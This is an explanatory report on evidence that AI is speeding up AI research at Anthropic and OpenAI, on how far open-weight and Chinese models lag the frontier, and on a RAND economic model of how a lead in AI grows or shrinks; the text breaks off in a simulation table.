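Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well. Most of the team still settled on about two, partly because of evidence they could not publish. The team said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

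Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the improvement since. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation supports the lower estimate, and the second supports the higher one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It thought factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025, but tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet contributing very significantly on its own to the most important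 parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, but a company that is ahead has the strongest reason to withhold such information, so outsiders may know least about a speedup when it matters most. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

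Anthropic was also less sure in private than in public. In its August risk report, it said publicly that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

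The acceleration is also harder to see from outside because some of the strongest models are unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos models were a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. Even close observers had expected less acceleration; the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

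### Other explanations for the faster trend

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up this way until late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning that OpenAI got about a year earlier. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

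This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgment that AI now causes most of the speedup, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgment.

Part of the rise may also be a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that the scores fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's data count against a jump alone but fit a jump combined with a more modest acceleration quite well.

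### What the companies count

According to OpenAI's own measurements, published in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August.

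None of these figures measures discoveries. An agent that runs for eight hours counts as a full workday whether it finds something useful, makes a mistake or produces nothing. Running more agents in parallel raises the count without speeding up research in which each step depends on the one before. OpenAI's compute had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without better AI. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

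In November OpenAI reported success rates, which are closer to a measure of research. Working without human help, its agents finished 46 percent of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers still have to find out which tasks were finished. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

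Anthropic's figures have a similar weakness. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that the extra code could still mean each researcher gets more than twice as much done. The gain is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of research. In a simple model where coding has a one-third weight, eight times as much code doubles total output (8^⅓ = 2).

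That calculation holds only if the new code is as useful as the old. METR warned that AI might write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. Researchers might also be producing code that they would not have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as their normal code.

Researchers' impressions are not a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 20 percent longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) noted in a later survey report that the trial's participants had overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved so much since the trial that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them.

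METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think this probably made the measured speedup too low. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to join the comparison group. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests instead surveying employees who understand the different meanings of a speedup and have thought carefully about them, even if they are not a representative sample.

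### Longer tasks and better experiments

Tests outside AI companies show that models are rapidly improving at the skills AI research requires. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

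Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gave the same rate in early 2026, up from about threefold a year for the period before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Growth has not slowed yet, but it has not clearly sped up during 2026 either, so time horizons offer little evidence that progress in public models is still accelerating.

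AI did much worse when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find such abilities harder to train because success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

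AI already does better than human experts at choosing experiments, which also takes judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task, so it needed about 43 percent as much for the same result. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

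This result is directly relevant to the compute bottleneck, but Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the tasks, so the result does not show that AI can decide which problems a laboratory should work on. The recruited experts may also have been less skilled at this work than researchers at the leading companies.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speedup

Doubling overall progress may require making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

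Cotra first separates software from training compute, which METR says did not grow faster than before. If each had contributed half of progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). If software had contributed two thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough (⅓ + 2.5 × ⅔ = 2). Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

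Next, Cotra assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding software improvements. Software progress then grows with the square root of labor, so doubling progress takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Because the human workforce is growing no faster than before, help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the required speedup is about tenfold. She compares it to a researcher who experiences ten days of work for each day that passes outside.

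The result depends heavily on how much overall progress has sped up. The table applies her first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming software contributed between half and two thirds of earlier progress.

| Overall speedup | Software speedup | Labor speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

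If AI causes only 80 percent of a doubling, it raises the overall pace to 1.8 times the old one, and the labor speedup falls to between 4.8 and 6.8. The calculation also treats AECI scores as a measure of effective compute. If developers have become better at training models for well-specified tasks in particular, scores could rise faster than general capability, and a smaller speedup would explain them.

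Cotra's equal weights for labor and compute are a convenient assumption. If compute has a two-thirds weight, as its share of research spending suggests, the required increase in labor is the cube of the software speedup instead of the square, so tripling software progress would take 27 times the labor. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that compute is scarce. When the company restricted work on its Astra models, their reinforcement learning compute fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85 percent of the decline.

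However, AI may be helping researchers use compute better as well as adding labor. If it made each unit of experimental compute 2.3 times as productive, as in *TasteVal*, doubling progress would take about four times as much labor instead of nine (9 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 3.9). But if extra labor could not replace compute at all, no speedup of researchers would double progress, and METR's finding would need a different explanation.

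The last step, which raises the estimate from at most ninefold to about tenfold, depends on how long AI has been causing the acceleration. If hiring and other factors caused much of the acceleration in late 2025, AI has had less time to use up easy ideas. Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times, but this is weak support for her estimate. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Employees who finish tasks 12 times as fast may also be doing more low-value work. Cotra is probably right that labor has sped up by more than overall progress has, but a figure of three or four times is about as easy to defend as ten.

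### Naam's doubts and Patel's reply

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps improve itself but does not expect this to become self-sustaining. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong for that to happen. In a simple feedback model, this means each unit of improvement leads to 0.1 to 0.2 units of further improvement, so an initial gain of 10 units would level off at 11.1 to 12.5 units.

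Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace. Better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. When he published this in September, he also claimed there were no signs of acceleration, but that claim looks weaker since METR's assessment. He could still be right about the strength of the feedback loop, because progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate.

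However, estimates of that strength differ widely. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 15 percent is needed per index point and about 9 percent has been reached so far, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong as it is now. The 9 percent is probably too high, so the real gap may be larger, though not necessarily as large as Naam believes.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites this estimate in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he used to think it was most of a decade away or more.

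Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI already does best. AI can solve famous problems by persistently combining known ideas, but there is little evidence that it can invent profound new fields. This is a serious limitation for mathematicians, who want new concepts and understanding. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can measure. Patel gives the transformer as an example. A researcher he spoke to believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, since its main ingredients were already known.

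One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work in building general AI is defining good measures of success that a model cannot game. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods developed for one purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

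Patel's team also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Ho and Whitfill would take this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Patel draws the opposite conclusion, because most of the improvement in data came from better methods for filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine learning researchers, and perhaps AI, can develop without expertise in other fields.

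METR's failed evaluation designs support Wu's objection, since a good evaluation is the kind of measure that Patel's argument depends on. Checking an AI improvement is also more expensive than checking a proof. A computer can verify a proof at once, but confirming that a method still works at full scale may take a costly training run. Patel's comparison is strongest for research in which small, cheap experiments predict results at full scale.

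### A one-time speedup or a compounding one

METR's result is consistent with either steady or accelerating progress. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old pace, the next two years will bring what would once have taken four. If the pace doubles again each year, to four times and then eight times the old one, they will bring what would have taken twelve. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), but that is not evidence that acceleration will continue.

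The clearest sign of compounding would be benchmark scores that rise at an increasing rate. A faster but steady rise would point to a one-time speedup, and a jump followed by a return to the old pace would mean no lasting speedup. Developers would need harder benchmarks to distinguish these patterns, because Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum scores on many existing ones.

By Cotra's reasoning, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at a steady doubled pace. If models kept improving and progress only held at that pace, the feedback loop would be working but too weak to produce an explosion.

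We can test nostalgebraist's explanation by looking at OpenAI, which has already had its speedup from reasoning models and whose researchers now use agents heavily. OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time if agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, but not if Anthropic was only late to benefit from reasoning models.

The most direct evidence would show whether each generation of models speeds up work on the next. For its assessment, METR recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A company could use those dates to check whether software progress sped up in the following months, after allowing for changes in compute and staff, and whether each new model sped it up more than the last. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model's internal release and its effect on later models, so this check may take time. A company that ran it on its own unreleased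 models could know that its progress was compounding well before its rivals or any government did.

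## How quickly rivals catch up

At the end of 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best that anyone could pay to use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on December 3 using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

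The gap looked wider in cybersecurity. Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was then the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests.

### Measuring the lag

Both estimates count the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score, so they grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was already 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

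A backward-looking lag does not measure how far the leader has since advanced. Kimi would still have been 93 days behind if Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on December 3, had scored 500 instead of 368. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by four months on average in the first part of 2026. The average capability gap over the same period was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

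The measured lag also depends on the tests. Several groups evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and matched it to closed models of quite different ages. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index from Artificial Analysis, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses its own evaluations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity. It combines 70 short tasks with simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours.

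| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

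In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, so it is not clear that cybersecurity skills spread more slowly than others. Task length may matter more. AISI found a larger gap on long attacks, though it has fewer tests of these and treats them as weaker evidence. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported a similar lag on three new simulated networks, where Kimi matched a closed model released about five months before Kimi's weights.

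Benchmark scores can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. A developer can tune its models to well-known tests, and old tests hide differences once every good model scores near the maximum. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares each generation of models on benchmarks from its own period. Average scores also hide uneven abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that an open model ranked first for website code, but that DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41 percent at finding several facts in a million-token text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent.

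Scores can also overstate how far behind a follower is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its set-up to them. Raschka's dates have a similar effect because they count from November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it had offered the model as a product in October. Counting from October would cut the lag at release from 64 days to between one and two months. That is the right way to measure how far Moonshot was behind Anthropic, while the November date is right for measuring when anyone could run such a model.

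A leader's nearest rivals are usually other companies that keep their model weights private. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released models within two weeks of each other. These models scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch's index, a difference well within the margin of error, while the best open-weight model at the time scored about 148. So a leader that is three months ahead of open-weight models may be only weeks ahead of its closest competitor, or not ahead at all.

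### How followers catch up

A published method saves rivals from repeating the failed experiments that led to it. For example, DeepSeek's account of how it trained its R1 reasoning model helped other developers build their own reasoning models. Released weights save even more work, because a company can start from a finished model and train it further. Weights mostly help developers who are well behind, since without further training they only let a developer match the released model.

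Employees who leave a company take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed at large scale. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now compete for the lead. Espionage can transfer the same kind of knowledge. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centre software while secretly working with Chinese companies. Public data do not show how many months rivals save through departing employees or espionage.

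Falling costs give more developers access to old capabilities. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for using a GPT-4-level model fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. But cheaper access to existing capabilities doesn't cover the cost of training a more capable model.

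A follower might use low prices to make up for weaker models. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. More attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if the attack includes a step it can never complete.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

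Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A follower sends the stronger model many problems, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets the follower buy finished answers without repeating the failed attempts the leader may have needed to teach its model each skill. But the follower has to choose problems that draw out the skills it wants, and it cannot start until it has access to the stronger model.

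In an advisory on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, as China tried to offset tighter American limits on its access to chips. Reuters noted that wider use of distillation could make those limits less effective.

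An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique.

The documents are good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but they do not show how many months distillation saves. Chinese companies also publish original research and build on each other's released weights. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, yet with Ergo it was about three months further behind, so having plenty of chips is not enough to stay close to the frontier. Moonshot may have distilled more, or it may be better at building models.

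When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to trusted cyber defenders, which would have made large-scale distillation difficult. Yet *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that about five months later GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete cyberattacks. This suggests that holding back one model does not stop others from catching up. It does not rule out distillation, because that same April OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5, which AISI found had made a similar jump in cyber ability.

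A better test would be a period in which American companies blocked most distillation. If Chinese models fell further behind within a few months, while their developers' chips and staff stayed the same, the American account would look much stronger.

### Secrecy and unreleased models

Public comparisons count a follower's lag from the date the leader releases a model, which may be months after the leader began using it internally. The follower may also have an unreleased model. The actual lag between two developers is the public lag plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's delay.

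Suppose a follower releases a comparable model three months after the leader. If the leader used its model internally for four months before release and the follower for one, the follower is actually six months behind (3 + 4 − 1). If the leader waited one month and the follower four, they are level. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of public ones. A delay of that size could double the gap measured from public releases or hardly change it, depending on how long the follower holds back its own models.

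Keeping a model internal also makes it harder for competitors to catch up. They cannot distil the model without access to its outputs, and they may not know which of its abilities are worth copying. A company that had automated much of its research would have a stronger reason to keep its best model internal, since that model would be helping to build the next one.

### Differences in compute

Followers can copy a method much faster than they can build a data centre. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the site used.

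They concluded that Horinger had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, with a range of 3 to 13 percent.

China's abundant electricity does not make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's data center in Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Epoch expects Colossus 2 to have a year earlier. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2 also gets about two and a half times as much computation from each megawatt as the Huawei site.

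Rivals lag much further behind in data centres than in models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger reached that level two years later. Kimi's three-month lag suggests that a developer with far less hardware of its own can stay close in model quality, at least while it can learn from the leader.

Comparing single sites somewhat exaggerates China's shortage, because Chinese companies can spread work over several data centres and rent capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is more than ten times Horinger's capacity, though it depends on foreign companies being willing and allowed to rent it out.

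China's own chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and consider it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need should ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold, so the overall gap would shrink only by about half.

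Compute may matter more once AI does most of the research. A developer with a fourteenth of the leader's hardware could run only a fourteenth as many copies of an equally efficient AI researcher. Distillation would still help it copy the leader's results, but only after the leader made them available.

### What a three-month lag is worth

METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which can be used to roughly convert a time lag into a capability gap. If the doubling time is D months and the follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. With a three-month lag, the leader can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)). If the leader can complete 27-hour tasks half of the time, the follower can do the same with 15-hour tasks.

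If automated research made progress six times as fast, the doubling time would fall to 0.6 months. The same three-month lag would then cover five doublings, a factor of 32. When the leader could do 27-hour tasks, the follower could do tasks of about 50 minutes.

| Doubling time | One-month lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.8 months | 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
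| 0.6 months | 3.2 | 32 | 1,024 |

At the fastest pace in the table, a follower would have to cut its lag to about two weeks to keep the gap at a factor of 1.8. Some of this widening has already happened. If task length triples each year, roughly the rate before 2024, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks 1.4 times as long as the follower can. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, the same lead makes them 2.2 times as long.

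### Whether the lag will shrink or grow

The lag in months has not clearly widened as progress has sped up. On the Artificial Analysis index, it reached almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and was between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity was 6–10 months through most of 2025, fell to 4–7 months in July 2026, and has broadly held since. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

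Extending these trends has not worked well. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the lags on one index and predicted that open models would catch up completely on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

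Mozilla's analysis of METR's data also suggests that open models are catching up with closed ones. In that analysis, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long, so if both rates continued, open models would overtake them in about 11 months. But METR more recently estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models, which is shorter than either figure, so frontier closed models may no longer be improving more slowly than open ones.

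Automated research could shorten the lag if followers had it too. Their AI could reproduce a published result in days, or figure out how a rival's product probably works. Gains in AI efficiency would help them do this with fewer chips.

The lag would grow if the leader automated its research well before anyone else. If the leader worked six times as fast while the follower kept the old pace, the gap would grow each month by five months of old-pace work. Secrecy and a shortage of compute would make it harder for the follower to catch up.

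To tell whether the internal lag is growing while the public one stays steady, researchers would need to know when each developer's staff first used a model and when it was released. They would also need to test leaders and followers on the same private tasks and record how long each of the leader's scores goes unmatched, including scores nobody has matched yet. If scores from late 2026 take longer to match than those from 2025, the lag is growing, even if each new open model appears only a few months behind.

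Comparing developers could then show whether automation is widening the gap, but companies would have to report how much of their research AI does and how much compute they use. If the companies that automate most pull away from rivals with similar compute, automation is probably the cause. If they pull away only from rivals with less compute, the difference in compute is the more likely cause.

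## When a lead grows and when it shrinks: an economic model

A follower can stay within a few months of the leader in AI models and still fall far behind economically, if the leader uses its AI more widely and spends the proceeds on hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 report by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the American research organisation RAND, models how this could happen. Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage, in which the lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore balance in time to matter.

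A small lead can meet the definition if it keeps growing, but a shrinking lead does not, even if it is large. The leader also does not have to be able to coerce anyone. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would bring military or political power.

In an author's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like those of DeepSeek's R1 model can close the gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment or computing infrastructure.

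### Four gaps and three equations

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- Technology (x): how much better the leader's AI is at raising productivity.
- Deployment (z): how much more AI labor the leader has at work in its economy.
- Hardware (h): how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.
- Income (y): how much more the leader produces per person.

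Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. With logarithms, effects that multiply can be added. When investment adjusts quickly, y = x + z, so a leader with technology twice as good and twice as much deployment has four times the income. When investment adjusts slowly, the same leader at first has only about 2.6 times the income (4^0.7), because it has not yet built the factories and equipment to match. Closing half of that capital shortfall takes 8 to 14 years.

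Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware. They fade after a set period, and the outcome then depends on the other terms.

Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader's technology. At λx = −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means the technology gap grows, because better technology helps the leader advance faster than the follower can copy.

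The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI at scale. It multiplies the smaller of z and h because a country learns nothing from AI it lacks the hardware to run. ρ measures the extent to which better technology widens deployment, and τ measures how strongly a hardware shortage limits it. μ measures how much a higher income adds to hardware.

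This β is unrelated to the one in the earlier model of AI research, where β measured how quickly ideas get harder to find. The λs also have a different meaning here.

Oddly, the hardware limit depends only on the gaps between the two countries, so it applies whenever the leader's deployment lead is larger than its hardware lead, even if both countries have more chips than they need.

### Three routes to a widening lead

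The simplest way for a lead to grow is for technology to improve itself, which the model represents as a positive λx. At λx = 0.1, the technology gap doubles about every seven years, even if deployment and hardware contribute nothing. Because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two technology levels, each doubling squares that ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

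A lead can also widen when technology spreads and λx is negative. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use generates data and experience, and these make the AI better still. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

βρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. The table applies this to three of Sytsma's examples, which he chose to illustrate the possibilities, not to make forecasts.

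| Example | λx and λz | β and ρ | βρ | λx·λz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Scaling wall | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0625 |
| Stable gap | −0.15, −0.15 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0225 |

In the flywheel example, the loop is about 20 times as strong as the forces opposing it, and the gaps double roughly every year. In the scaling wall example, where AI progress stalls, the loop is less than a tenth as strong as those forces, and the gaps eventually halve about every four years.

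Growing deployment soon runs into the hardware limit, however. The lead then depends on the remaining route, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. When investment adjusts quickly, this loop widens the lead if

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

In the flywheel example, β is 0.9, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but it now takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. Sytsma calls this kind of lead a hardware moat, because the follower is too poor to build comparable capacity.

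Hardware scarcity can also protect the follower. The stable gap example meets the flywheel condition, so its lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. With μ at 0.05 and λh at −0.15, it fails the hardware condition, since 0.01 is less than 0.015. The lead therefore shrinks once hardware is scarce, but halving it takes about 30 years.

### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values of most of these terms, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest. Each run covered 20 years.

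| Head start | 100-fold income gap by year 20, fast investment | 100-fold income gap by year 20, slow investment |
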